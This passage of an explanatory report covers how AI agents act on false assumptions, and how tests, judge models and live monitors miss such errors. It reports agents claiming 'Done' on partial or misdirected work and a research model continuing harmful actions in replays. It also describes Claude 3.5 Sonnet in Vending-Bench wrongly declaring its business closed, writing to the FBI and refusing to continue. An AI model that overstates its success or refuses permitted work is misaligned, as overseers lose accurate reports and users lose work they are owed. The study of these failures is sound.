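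How an agent reached its conclusion is often easier to see with coding agents. Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims classified in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). In one case, the agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". But the pull request (the proposal to add the code to a project) was linked to a different branch, so it never received the agent's work. In another case, two tests of a database's indexes passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but in some situations the code stopped before it created the indexes. Both agents treated real but partial successes as evidence that the whole task was done.

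One developer tested a browser agent running on Llama 3.3 70B. After logging in to a website, the agent correctly took the "Logout" link as a sign that it had succeeded. It then clicked the link, which logged it out, and cited the "Login" link that appeared as proof that it had logged in. The login task ended in a silent failure in 34 of 89 runs, and the developer at first presented this as a general property of browser agents. The developer retracted that claim after two new tasks designed to reproduce the problem produced no silent failures in ten runs. Two other models later failed silently on several other tasks but passed the login task every time, so results like these depend heavily on which model is tested on which task.

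### Do current models correct themselves?

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models of the time generally didn't improve their answers to reasoning questions by reviewing them without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse. That result is now mainly of historical interest for agents, because models have changed and an agent receives new observations as it works that it can use to correct itself. Agents recovered without help in most of the successful terminal runs described in the previous section.

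Agents seem to recover much less reliably from an assumption they have built on for hours. The research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging event in Anthropic's July disclosure, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model rarely stopped again. The table compares these replays with ones in which the model got help, and with similar tests of Mythos 5 near its harmful actions.

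| Model | What the researchers added | Share of replays that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Research model | Nothing | 5.5% |
| Research model | A neutral opening to its reasoning | 14% |
| Research model | An opening that said the situation was real | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits, three turns earlier | 40% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, immediately before | 90% |

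If the research model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if the same reasoning recurs each time, it might never stop, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The reminder's fading effect suggests that the reasoning does recur, since three turns of the model's own activity undid much of that effect. This resembles the self-conditioning seen in earlier models, except that they repeated wrong answers and this model continued a course of action.

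Newer models do better in some of these replays. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every replay, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Mythos 5 itself in 23%. But Opus 5 almost never held back when the research model began to engage its target's neighbours. Where the research model had recognised a real company, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of replays and Opus 5 in none. All these models were continuing a transcript that another model had written, so the figures are only a rough guide to how they would behave in their own runs.

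Training seems to affect how readily a model explains evidence away. Anthropic built 12 scenarios that had drawn biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other models, and had a judge model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. A version given more training on appropriate limits, including impossible tasks where the right response was to accept failure, averaged 2.8. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6, though the scenarios may favour them because Anthropic selected ones where earlier models had reasoned badly.

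Anthropic had tried a few such training tasks on an early version of Mythos 5. It left them out of the released version, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the released version much more usable, but the company now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

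## Why do tests, reviewers and automated judges miss it?

A test, a person or a second model may catch a false assumption that the agent misses. Unlike the agent, they didn't do the earlier work, so they aren't biased toward defending it. But they often rely on the same record or assumption as the agent, so they can pass work that is wrong.

### A crisis that never happened

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. Several of its 40 or so scheduled jobs collect and summarise information, and it sends the results to Wu, its owner, through chat apps.

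One nightly job used a language model to extract the main points from about 290 notes and then look for connections between them. A malformed character in text from a web page made the job break off while writing a request to the model. The server answered the incomplete request with an error message. The job wrongly printed such messages to the same output as its results, and the next program stored lines like "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as though they were points from the notes.

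The model looked for connections, as instructed, and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.) The assistant sent the analysis to Wu in a routine digest. Every test had passed, and no alarm had gone off. The most important repair was a three-character change that sent the error messages to a separate output.

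### Eight weeks in one system

This was one of 22 incidents that Wu documented between 9 April and 2 June 2026. They went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, although Wu also describes a nine-hour outage, in which three alarms failed, that seems to fall outside that range. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual pieces of code, and 827 further checks on its rules and configuration. These kept passing during most of the incidents. A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, often because something looked slightly wrong, such as a shallow digest or a missing analysis.

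These figures come from a single system, and the incidents weren't classified independently. Wu classified them with Claude, which had also helped build the assistant and had drafted the paper. Wu suggests that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner.

The study also can't show how often tests miss an error. Wu included an incident only if the automated indicators had stayed green while the system was failing, so the sample omits anything the tests caught in time. It also omits failures that nobody had discovered by June, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days. The study is much more useful for understanding how the failures got past the checks.

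### Every part worked as designed

Most automatic checks cover one component or one step. They are bad at catching a false assumption because the steps that follow from it can all be correct.

In the 13-hour incident, the assistant finished a task and wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md. It treated this as an ordinary file, but the surrounding software had reserved that name. Whenever the file contained text, the software instructed the model to reply with a short code if nothing needed attention. Another component removed the code from outgoing messages because it wasn't meant for people. As a result, Wu got empty replies for 13 hours.

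The assistant had saved the file correctly, the model had followed its instructions, and the messaging component had removed the code as it should. Separate tests of all three would have passed. A test that sent the assistant an ordinary question and waited for an answer would have exposed the failure at once, but only if it ran after the assistant wrote the file.

Information can also disappear between components that each behave reasonably. For two days, an evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up a backup model provider's free quota. The provider's reply included this explanation, but the first program wrapped the reply in a general error, the second didn't read the contents, and the third kept only the error's number and name. The failure did produce an alert, but it didn't help anybody find the cause.

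Wu concludes that the individual parts were simple and that the incidents came from combinations of them. Tests struggle with this because forty jobs make 780 possible pairs, before counting the files and services they share, and a developer will test only the combinations that seem likely to matter.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

A developer who misunderstands how a program will run can easily build the same misunderstanding into its tests. One component of Wu's assistant looked for a registry file in three places, but the live system kept the file in a fourth. The tests passed because they put the file where the code expected it. In production, the component kept running without the registry for five days.

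In another case, 12 tests used text with a heading style that the real program never produced. All 12 passed, even though the assistant was sending three messages instead of four. An agent that writes both a program and its tests runs the same risk, because it bases both on the same reading of the task.

Some checks didn't test anything. The program that ran Wu's configuration checks looked for each check's code in a particular field, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran an empty string for each of these, got no error and recorded a pass. Wu found the problem only after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which didn't report the fault.

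The 60-day incident involved a similar mistake with diagnostic tools. A backup to an external drive kept failing because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to the disk. The tools that Wu's system used to investigate were subject to the same restriction, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as "normal/empty". An empty result could mean that there was nothing to find or that the tool had no permission to look. (GPT-5 made much the same mistake in the terminal run described earlier, when it took a command's silence as a sign that it was in the right folder.)

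Wu later reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the daily audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught them. It couldn't have fully caught any, though it might have given partial warning of two. The way the incidents were selected nearly guarantees that zero, because an incident the audit caught promptly wouldn't have had a silent phase. More informatively, the audit had no check for that kind of problem in 12 of the 15 cases, so more careful work on the existing checks wouldn't have helped. The checks Wu added afterwards would fully or largely prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring, so the audit was much better at stopping old mistakes from returning than at finding new ones.

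### Reading the record without seeing the world

A reviewer often gets only the agent's record of its work. If the record shows that the agent saved a file, the reviewer can check whether that step was sensible but not whether the right file is on the disk.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models that could only read the record of an agent's work with judges that could also search the web or inspect the files, databases and documents as the agent had left them. The judges had to decide whether the work was correct in 516 records covering web research, files, databases and office documents.

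The researchers scored the judges with F1, which combines precision P (the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right) and recall R (the share of true positives that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With access to the world, GPT-5 mini's score as a judge rose from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. Only the access changed, so this is good evidence that it caused the improvement. DeepSeek with access also beat Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest score of the 13 judges without access, at 75.1.

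If half of the work is correct, a judge that approves everything gets an F1 of 66.7, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. Eight of the 13 judges without access scored below that, although the actual share of correct work may not have been exactly half.

The benefit of access varied a lot by task. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on presentations, where a written list of clicks reveals little about how the slides turned out, but less than 2 points on databases. Extra reasoning helped less reliably. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its overall score by almost 4 points, but raising it further to high lowered the score by 2.

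A judge can also make false assumptions. Wu added a daily job in which a language model criticised the previous day's output. The model found real problems, including one fabrication. But it also looked for a file in the wrong place and, because it received only a sample of the text, wrongly reported that the assistant had cut a message short.

### Confident wording and plausible numbers

Advani, cited in the previous section, also tested whether judge models could detect false success. Five judges from 2024 and 2025 read customer-service transcripts and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

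The highest score for any judge, under any prompt, was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message included, and 0.63 when given the full task specification, which even the agent hadn't seen. So missing task information doesn't explain most of the problem.

The agent's wording seems to explain more of why judges miss these errors. The judges were consistently more suspicious of agents that admitted failure than of agents that falsely claimed success. A failure is easy to detect when the agent reports it, but a confident false report contains language that usually accompanies success.

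Advani got better results from much simpler classifiers trained on the words and word pairs in the transcripts. They scored about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen. These classifiers learn how false successes tend to be worded, and they don't check what actually happened either. Their scores fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse.

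Advani's comparison for practical use is harder to accept. Advani reports that if a company reviewed the most suspicious 10% of runs, a classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge only 13%. But the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge would find no more than 22% of the false successes in the judge's sample if it could flag only 10% of the runs.

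Advani's AppWorld result has a similar weakness. The best judge scored only 0.54, but every run in that test had failed, so a perfect judge would have given them all the same verdict and scored 0.5.

Numbers can mislead a reviewer too. In *Plausible but Wrong*, a case study presented at the ICML conference, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested the research system CMBAgent. Fourteen of the tasks required calculations with CAMB, a standard program that models the radiation left over from the early universe. One automatic check tested only the output's form, such as whether the file had enough points and covered the right range. Another compared the numbers with a reference solution.

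Without CAMB's documentation, the system passed the check on form in 62% of runs. In about 47% of all runs, or roughly three-quarters of those that passed, it got the settings largely right but the numbers wrong. With the documentation, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.85 out of 1, but two tasks still went wrong almost every time. In one, most runs left out an option, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000. An astronomer who read the graph's axis would probably notice that error, so it would mainly get past checks that ignored the values.

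A subtler case came from one of four larger research tasks, in which the system had to estimate two quantities from observations of exploding stars. It estimated the share of the universe's energy that is dark energy at 0.722, very close to the published 0.720. The other quantity was the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding. According to Rawat and Flek, these data can't determine it without a separate measurement of distance. The system reported a value anyway, which reflected only the range of 50 to 90 that it had allowed at the start.

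The middle of that range is 70, and most real measurements fall between about 67 and 74. An answer near 70 would therefore look right to a reviewer who compared it with the literature, even though it contained no information from the data.

The prompt printed in Rawat and Flek's paper asks for both quantities, so the system was following instructions when it included the Hubble constant, although they describe it as an unauthorised addition to the task. The system's mistake was to accept the request and report the result without a warning. Rawat and Flek found no adequate warning in any of the four research tasks, and in one of them the system's estimates of a galaxy's mass also differed almost a thousandfold between runs. The system used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and attempted each research task at most five times, so newer systems may well do better.

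### Can a monitor catch the error during the run?

A reviewer who reads one finished result can't see that other runs would have produced different ones, and by then the work is done. A monitor that follows the run could in principle flag a problem before the work is finished.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao and colleagues tested this on 600 of their terminal runs, half of which had failed. They cut the runs off at various points to make 2,659 partial runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each one without knowing how the full run ended, and judged whether it had already passed lock-in, the step after which the agent never recovered.

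The monitor was right 82% of the time when it classified a run as lost. But it detected only 18.2% of lost runs when given only the task name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Its median lead time was zero, so it typically gave no warning before lock-in, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before that point.

The monitor's lead time was zero partly because the researchers asked it whether lock-in had already happened. Even a monitor that always answered correctly would have had the same lead time. One that looked for early signs of trouble might give more warning. The low recall is stronger evidence against the monitor, because the monitor missed most of the runs that were already lost.

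The 82% also depends on what share of the runs are lost. On early parts of successful runs, the monitor raised a false alarm 2–3% of the time. If that rate were 2.5% throughout, and the monitor recognised 28.8% of lost runs, about 56% of its alarms would be right in a setting where only a tenth of partial runs were lost.

How much the requirements helped depended on the type of error.

| Type of error | Recognised from the task's name | Recognised with the requirements |
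|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of knowledge or ability | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| All | 18.2% | 28.8% |

Some failures, which Zhao and colleagues call self-revealing, are visible in the agent's behaviour. If an agent keeps trying to download a package and getting a network error, an observer can see the problem without knowing what the package is for. Other failures, which they call specification-relative, are visible only when the result is compared with what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks for a report in euros and the agent produces one in dollars. Every command succeeds, and an observer who doesn't know about the request for euros has no reason to object.

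Even with the requirements, the monitor missed about two-thirds of the false premises. One likely reason is that requirements describe the goal and contain little about the state of the computer. They might specify which repository a website belongs in, but they won't show which folder the agent is in.

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether failure could be predicted from the structure of partial runs, mostly with statistical methods. On customer-service tasks, no method reached an AUROC of 0.70, even with the complete run. On software tasks, a method that used only the size of the run scored 0.79 after the first quarter. But failed runs in that collection tended to be shorter, so the size of the first quarter could partly indicate how long the whole run would be. A live monitor can't tell when a run is a quarter complete, because the total length isn't known yet.

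### Can a judge find the step that caused the failure?

Once someone knows a run has failed, a judge model can read the whole log and look for the cause. This should be easier than live monitoring, but judges still often identify the wrong step as the cause.

*CatchBench* includes 126 failed runs from Who&When, the collection of team failures described earlier. GPT-5.5 named the same decisive step as the human annotators in 45% of them, compared with 12% for a random choice. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did little better, scoring between 45% and 50% in separate tests. The judges read at most 1,500 characters of each step, so they may not have seen some of the evidence.

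Reading a run one step at a time doesn't seem to make this easier. In *ReCast* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna read failed runs this way and chose the labelled step in only 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the collection. These models are smaller than the best in *CatchBench*, so the gap between the two papers' results may have little to do with the method. But *CatchBench* also compared ways of questioning the same judge, and alternatives to showing it the whole log at once rarely improved the result.

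Some misses may be reasonable disagreements, because the people who labelled Who&When were sometimes unsure. A judge that correctly traced the failure to an earlier flaw in the agents' plan would also be marked wrong.

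## Can the error be corrected once the agent has acted on it?

Once an agent has acted on a false assumption, three things may need correcting: the assumption, the agent's record and the effects of its action. Suppose the agent that pays invoices learns a day late that the amounts were in dollars. It will convert the next batch correctly, but the tidied spreadsheet still has the heading "Amount (EUR)", and the suppliers still have the wrong sums. The heading and the payments have to be corrected separately.

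Some agent software saves checkpoints, copies of the agent's history and files that it can return to after a mistake. Wang and colleagues at Villanova University judged that going back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed team runs described earlier. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agents would have made the same error again. Agents that tried to repair the damage themselves usually made a new plan or tried again. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the assumption behind it, so the same loop came back in a different form.

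Wang and colleagues use a small model to illustrate how much correction matters. Let c be the share of runs that are free of error after a given step, and x the share that contain an error but could still recover. At the next step these become

c′ = (1 − q)c + rx

x′ = qc + (1 − r − b)x

where q is the chance that an error enters, r the chance that the agent corrects it, and b the chance that it ruins the run for good. With q = 3% and b = 5%, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never corrects anything, and about 64% survive if r is 25%. Even an r of 5% brings the figure to 31%. These probabilities are invented, and the model assumes that a correction really removes the error, which none of the agents' responses in the 95 runs fully did.

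### Telling the agent or tidying its history

Models tend to make more mistakes when their input contains earlier ones, as the adding experiment showed. Pakhomov and colleagues at Salesforce used the grid tasks described earlier to test whether a history without the mistakes is safer. They stopped runs about two-thirds of the way through, at 319 points where an agent had put a wrong value in the grid. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over for up to 24 steps. At each point, the grid was the same, wrong value included, but the history came in four versions.

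With the truthful note in the table below, the researchers told the agent which action was mistaken, what the right value was and that the grid still held the wrong one. The neutral note had the same length and position but no guidance. For the rewritten history, they changed the agent's own action and its receipt so that the agent seemed to have set the right value. They measured recovery as the share of the next three unfinished or wrongly filled squares that held the right value at the end. These usually included the mistaken square.

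| History given to the model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% |
| Original with a neutral note | 50.6% |
| Original with a truthful note | 65.8% |
| Rewritten to hide the mistake | 43.7% |

Giving the model the correct value in a note helped, but rewriting its earlier action to contain that value did harm. A model that simply copied whatever value it saw would have done better with the rewritten history than with the original. One explanation is that models use the history to work out which squares are left, and don't return to one that seems finished. The original history also marks the square as finished, but it still shows the wrong value, which the model might notice. This would explain only part of the loss, because 4.1 of the 6.4 lost points came from other squares, and the researchers don't know why.

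The square named in the truthful note accounted for 11.6 of the 15.2 points gained over the neutral note. In a separate set of runs, a note that marked the value as wrong without giving the right one had no detectable benefit, although the agents had tools for looking values up. A note with only the right value gained 11.7 points over the original history, but a harness often can't supply that value because it doesn't know it.

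The team also tried repairing the grid itself. The repair raised scores by 3.1 points when the history still showed the mistake, and by 7.0 points when the researchers had rewritten the history too. This would be expected if the history needs to match the grid, but the difference was small and clear only for Sonnet 5. With GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rewritten history lowered scores by 5.5 and 7.5 points even when the repaired grid matched it, so for those models, at least, being false can't be the only problem with a rewritten history.

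The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truth either. The note was a user message at the end of the history, and it said that work remained. The rewritten action came earlier, looked like the agent's own and implied that the square was done. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that older models flag an error more readily when it seems to be the user's than when it seems to be their own, which could favour the note whether or not it was true. Separating these effects would require a false note and a truthful rewrite, and the team tested neither. Also, 71% of runs used all 24 steps, so some agents may have run out of steps, although the gap was already there after six.

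### Receipts that don't match the world

In a second experiment, the team varied the actual state of the database as well. In 65 kinds of task on AppWorld, the benchmark that imitates everyday apps, they stopped an agent just after its first successful change to a database. They then either left the change in place or removed it. Independently, they either kept the app's success message or replaced it with an error message saying the operation had not taken effect. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 went on to complete the whole task.

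| Receipt | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

With accurate receipts, the models completed 45% and 49% of the tasks, so it made little difference whether the change still had to be made. False receipts lowered the completion rate by 17 percentage points in one case and 10 in the other. The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models. The value of a success receipt clearly depended on the database for six of the eight models by the stricter statistical standard, and for all but GPT-4o mini by the looser one.

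A false failure receipt did damage partly because it led the agent to repeat a change that had already been made. In tasks where the change added a new entry, Sonnet 5 added the entry a second time in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt and in 4% after a true success receipt. GPT-5.5 showed no clear increase. After a success receipt, the models made the request again in 53% of runs when the change was missing but in only 10% when it was there, so they must often have found out that it was missing.

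The receipts differed in content as well as truth, which limits what the experiment can show. The failure receipt stated explicitly that no data had changed, which may have caused some of the duplicates, whereas the success receipt was the app's ordinary confirmation. The researchers also edited one item at a time by hand, and didn't test any real system for summarising an agent's history or handing it to another agent. But the same success receipt helped with one database and hurt with the other, so a developer can't judge an edited history from its text alone.

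### Undoing the effect

The duplicates in AppWorld are an example of a wider problem. When an agent gets no reply from a payment service, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks from 2026 that measure how often actions are duplicated in situations like this. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated a change that was still in progress, or that the system had delivered twice, in 56–74% of episodes.

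The usual remedy for duplicate requests is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. According to Wang and colleagues, adding a key to every change cut LIMBO's duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, and the wording or details may differ. If the key is calculated from the request's text, the repeat may then have a different key, in which case the service will treat it as new.

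Restoring a checkpoint can cause the same problem. It returns the agent's history and files to an earlier state but doesn't reverse a payment, so an agent that has lost its record of paying may pay again. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers found such faults in five agent frameworks and demonstrated a double payment.

If an action has already affected someone else, the agent can only try to offset it with another action, such as a refund or a correction, which can also fail. It is safer to hold outgoing payments and messages in a queue until they pass a check, because then there is nothing to undo. This delays the work and doesn't help with actions that can't wait.

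### Which precautions would have reached the error?

Preventing the error would make all three repairs unnecessary. For each of the 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues recorded which kinds of precaution would have checked the part that went wrong and could have acted on it, and then chose the most direct one.

| Precaution | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
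| Independent judge reading the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task terms fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the world | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for ending a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
| Source stored with each fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Automatic rules about permitted actions | 30 | 3 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Enforced rules for communication between agents | 18 | 4 |
| Keeping untrusted data apart from instructions | 4 | 1 |
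| Checkpoints | 1 | 0 |

These figures are judgements by the same Claude model that labelled the errors, and nobody reran the agents with the precaution in place. A checkpoint doesn't detect errors, so something else has to notice the error first, which is why the checkpoint figure differs from the 35 runs that a restored state would have saved.

The judge ranks highest because contrary evidence usually goes unused, and a judge could read it. But the judges in the previous section often missed errors that were in front of them, so the 70 runs are probably closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Because every run in the sample failed, the table can't show how often each precaution would have interrupted work that was going well.

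**Fixing the task's terms.** Before the agent starts, someone writes down the required outcome, what is out of scope, what evidence will count as success and what the agent may change. These terms stay the same when the plan changes. In the teams whose manager passed on a garbled question, a later agent could then compare its version with the original. In the Alex Turner run, written terms could have ruled out changes to the user directory. They can't help when they are false to begin with, and writing them down may make them harder to question. Some indirect evidence supports written terms. The monitor of terminal runs recognised more of the ignored requirements when it had them in writing, though it still missed most.

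**Storing a source with each fact** was most often the direct remedy, mainly because so many of the failures began with a fabrication. If agents could store only claims that had a source, a testing agent couldn't have recorded a result from a test it never ran. In the invoice example, the heading would read "EUR (guessed, no currency in file)", and the next agent would have a reason to check. Wang and colleagues also want memory to record when the agent observed a fact and which conclusions depend on it, so that a correction can reach those conclusions too.

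One experiment suggests that tracking sources can cause fewer false alarms than adding reviewers. Several AI monitors had to approve payments, and a false document could fool them all if they all relied on it. A rule that counted independent sources wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. But a source label only shows where a claim came from. If a research database ignores a filter and returns the wrong count, the agent can label the source correctly and still pass on the error.

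An agent can check the database just before it pays or deletes something, rather than rely on its own notes. This is the most direct way to catch a mismatch between the notes and the environment, but it works only if the agent can see the relevant part of the environment and the reading is up to date. The environment can also change between the check and the action. Some databases guard against this by accepting a change only if the entry hasn't changed since the agent read it. Wang and colleagues mention one harness that updates its list of task facts only from such readings, and say that it improved results on terminal and desktop tasks.

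**Asking the user.** In the experiments described earlier, asking clarifying questions led to large gains when the user knew the missing detail. Asking is less useful when the user has to find a mistake that the agent hasn't noticed. In a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, cited by Wang and colleagues, participants ran general checks that weren't aimed at the likely errors, so they missed silent defects but were still confident.

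The human time needed also depends on how well the system chooses which work to pass to people. Wang and colleagues describe two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%.

### Keeping an explicit list of assumptions

If the agent's assumptions are in a separate list, the agent or a program can change one without rewriting the whole history. Several research groups have measured how such lists affect agents, mostly in text-based games.

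In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a program that tracks where each object in a simulated home could be. At first, every place the game allows is equally likely. When the agent looks in a place and doesn't find the object, the program sets that place's probability to zero and scales up the others. For example, if the fridge is one of five possible places and the object isn't there, the other four rise from 20% to 25% each. The agent can ask the program where an object might be before deciding where to look.

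This helped all three models tested, especially on tasks they found hard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little in two games it had nearly mastered, but substantially more in a third where it had to navigate a grid. In one household task, it had to heat an egg that was in the rubbish bin. Without the list, it used up all its steps searching elsewhere, including places where eggs never appear in the game. With the list, it checked the more likely places first and then found the egg in the bin.

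The egg example also shows a weakness in the comparison. The program contained the game's rules about where objects can start, so the agent received new facts as well as a better way to organise its own. A version that only recorded what the agent had seen helped less, but it also lacked those rules. The researchers wrote the lists by hand for each game and say they tested only whether accurate beliefs are useful. An inaccurate list could do harm in the same way as a false record. If the agent misreads the contents of a drawer, the program rules out the right place and sends the agent everywhere else.

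The *EvoBelief* agent, built by Wang and colleagues at Amazon and Tulane University, has to learn its list of rules from experience. Each rule is a prediction that an action will have a certain effect under certain conditions, which the agent can then test. If later observations contradict a rule, the agent first narrows it to the cases that the evidence still supports. It stops using the rule if too little evidence remains.

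In one household task, an agent without learned rules tried to cool a mug from the other side of the kitchen. This had no effect, and the agent still hadn't recovered after 50 decisions. *EvoBelief* had learned a rule from cooling bread and lettuce, so it went to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions. Across 134 such tasks, the learned rules raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 43% to 66%. The gain shrank to 11 points when both versions also had a memory of past actions and their results. Much of the benefit for this model therefore came from remembering what had happened, whether as rules or as a record of past actions.

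A better test of correction is a series of 40 short puzzles in which the key that opened a door changed without warning after the twentieth puzzle. In the two main versions of the puzzles, *EvoBelief* solved 62% and 78% before the change and 95% and 82% after it. When the old rule failed, the agent dropped it and found a new one by experimenting. A version of the agent that relied on the model's own expectations solved almost none before or after the change, because the puzzles had other odd rules. In an easier version of the puzzles, it solved about half, while *EvoBelief* solved around 80%.

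### What does checking cost?

*EvoBelief* uses some of its moves for experiments instead of the task. In the household tasks, it still needed fewer decisions and fewer model calls per task than the version without learned rules. A failed experiment in a text game wastes only a few moves, but in a live payment system the experiment itself can be irreversible. Wang and colleagues say that such tests would need strict risk limits or human approval.

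Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, measured the price of caution in a classic puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the right side 85% of the time. After one report, the expected value of opening the door that seems safe is

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

A second report that agrees with the first raises the probability from 85% to 97% and the expected value to about +6.7, so one more check is well worth a point.

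GPT-4o on its own always opened a door without listening again, and it chose correctly in 32 of 40 games. When a separate program calculated the probabilities and showed them to the model, it listened 1.45 times on average and chose correctly in 38 of 40. This took 2.45 calls to the model per game instead of 1, and 1,270 tokens instead of 459. Without the calculation, asking the model to describe its beliefs in words didn't change its success rate in this game.

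This evidence is weak because the improvement was only six games, and the same set-up won only 21 of 25 games in a further test. The abstract also claims better returns on a second task, an attack on a simulated computer network, but the differences there were too uncertain to rank the methods. The calculation also assumes that errors in the reports are independent. If a faulty sensor gives the same wrong answer every time, listening again uses up another step and creates false confidence.

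The same reasoning applies to checks in general. If p is the chance that an assumption is false, d the chance that a check reveals this, and L the loss it would prevent, the check is worth making when

p × d × L > cost of the check + expected cost of false alarms

Suppose the invoice agent assumes the wrong currency for 5% of invoices, and opening the original invoice reveals the mistake 90% of the time. If a wrong payment costs £2,000 to sort out, checking before paying saves an average of £90 per invoice. If the agent is only drafting a summary, where a mistake costs £10 to correct, the same check saves 45p. This is a good reason to concentrate checks before irreversible actions rather than spread them evenly over the run.

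False alarms can do more harm than a check prevents. The counting check described earlier nearly eliminated wrong answers on the faulty catalogue, but it also lost most of the correct answers on the working one. Needless questions cause similar harm, as with the workplace agents that stopped to ask about conflicts that didn't exist. In the tiger puzzle, Chattopadhayay and Halder also tried a version that never updated its probabilities after listening. The odds given to the model stayed at 50:50, and in 23 of 25 games it kept listening until time ran out.

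## How can simulation expose these errors before deployment?

Every check takes time or resources, so a team needs to know which false assumptions its agent is likely to act on. In a simulated world, testers can cause the mistakes themselves and know exactly what was true at each step. If the team instead waits for errors to appear in real use, the mistakes harm customers, and some silent errors are never found.

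### What the tester can see

A simulated world is a program running on the tester's computer, so the tester can save the world's whole state after every action and compare it with what the agent saw, said and did.

This makes it much easier to trace an error to its source. Suppose an agent writes that its order has arrived, but the simulated storeroom is empty. If a tool had listed the goods as in stock there, the record was false, but if it had only given an expected date, the record was true and the agent misread it. The annotators in earlier sections often had to settle such questions by judgement because nobody had saved the state of the world.

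Agents don't usually list their assumptions, so the tester has to infer many of them from the agent's actions. An instruction to fill a vending machine with cola makes sense only if there is cola in the storeroom. A program can check the storeroom every time the agent gives that instruction and catch a mismatch at the step where it occurs, even if the agent never mentions that it assumed the cola was there.

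### A vending machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could run a simple business over months of simulated time. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, keep the machine stocked, set prices and collect the cash. A second agent, which stood in for a human worker, moved goods from the storeroom to the machine when the first agent told it to.

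A program tracked the money, stock and time, and calculated each day's sales from the prices, product range, weekday, season and weather. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using web searches about the real companies. The agent could see the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

Every model had runs that went off course, usually for the same reason. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed that the goods had arrived and told the second agent to stock the machine. But deliveries could come later in the day, and in those cases the second agent reported that the goods were missing. Checking again in the evening would have solved this, but the agent often looked for a bigger problem to explain the missing goods.

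In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock the machine and came to believe the business would fail after ten days without sales. The actual rule was ten consecutive days of failing to pay the $2 fee, and the model had plenty of money. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it had closed the business. When the fee kept leaving its account, it concluded that someone was stealing from it and wrote to the FBI. The harness kept prompting it to continue, but it refused, saying the business was dead.

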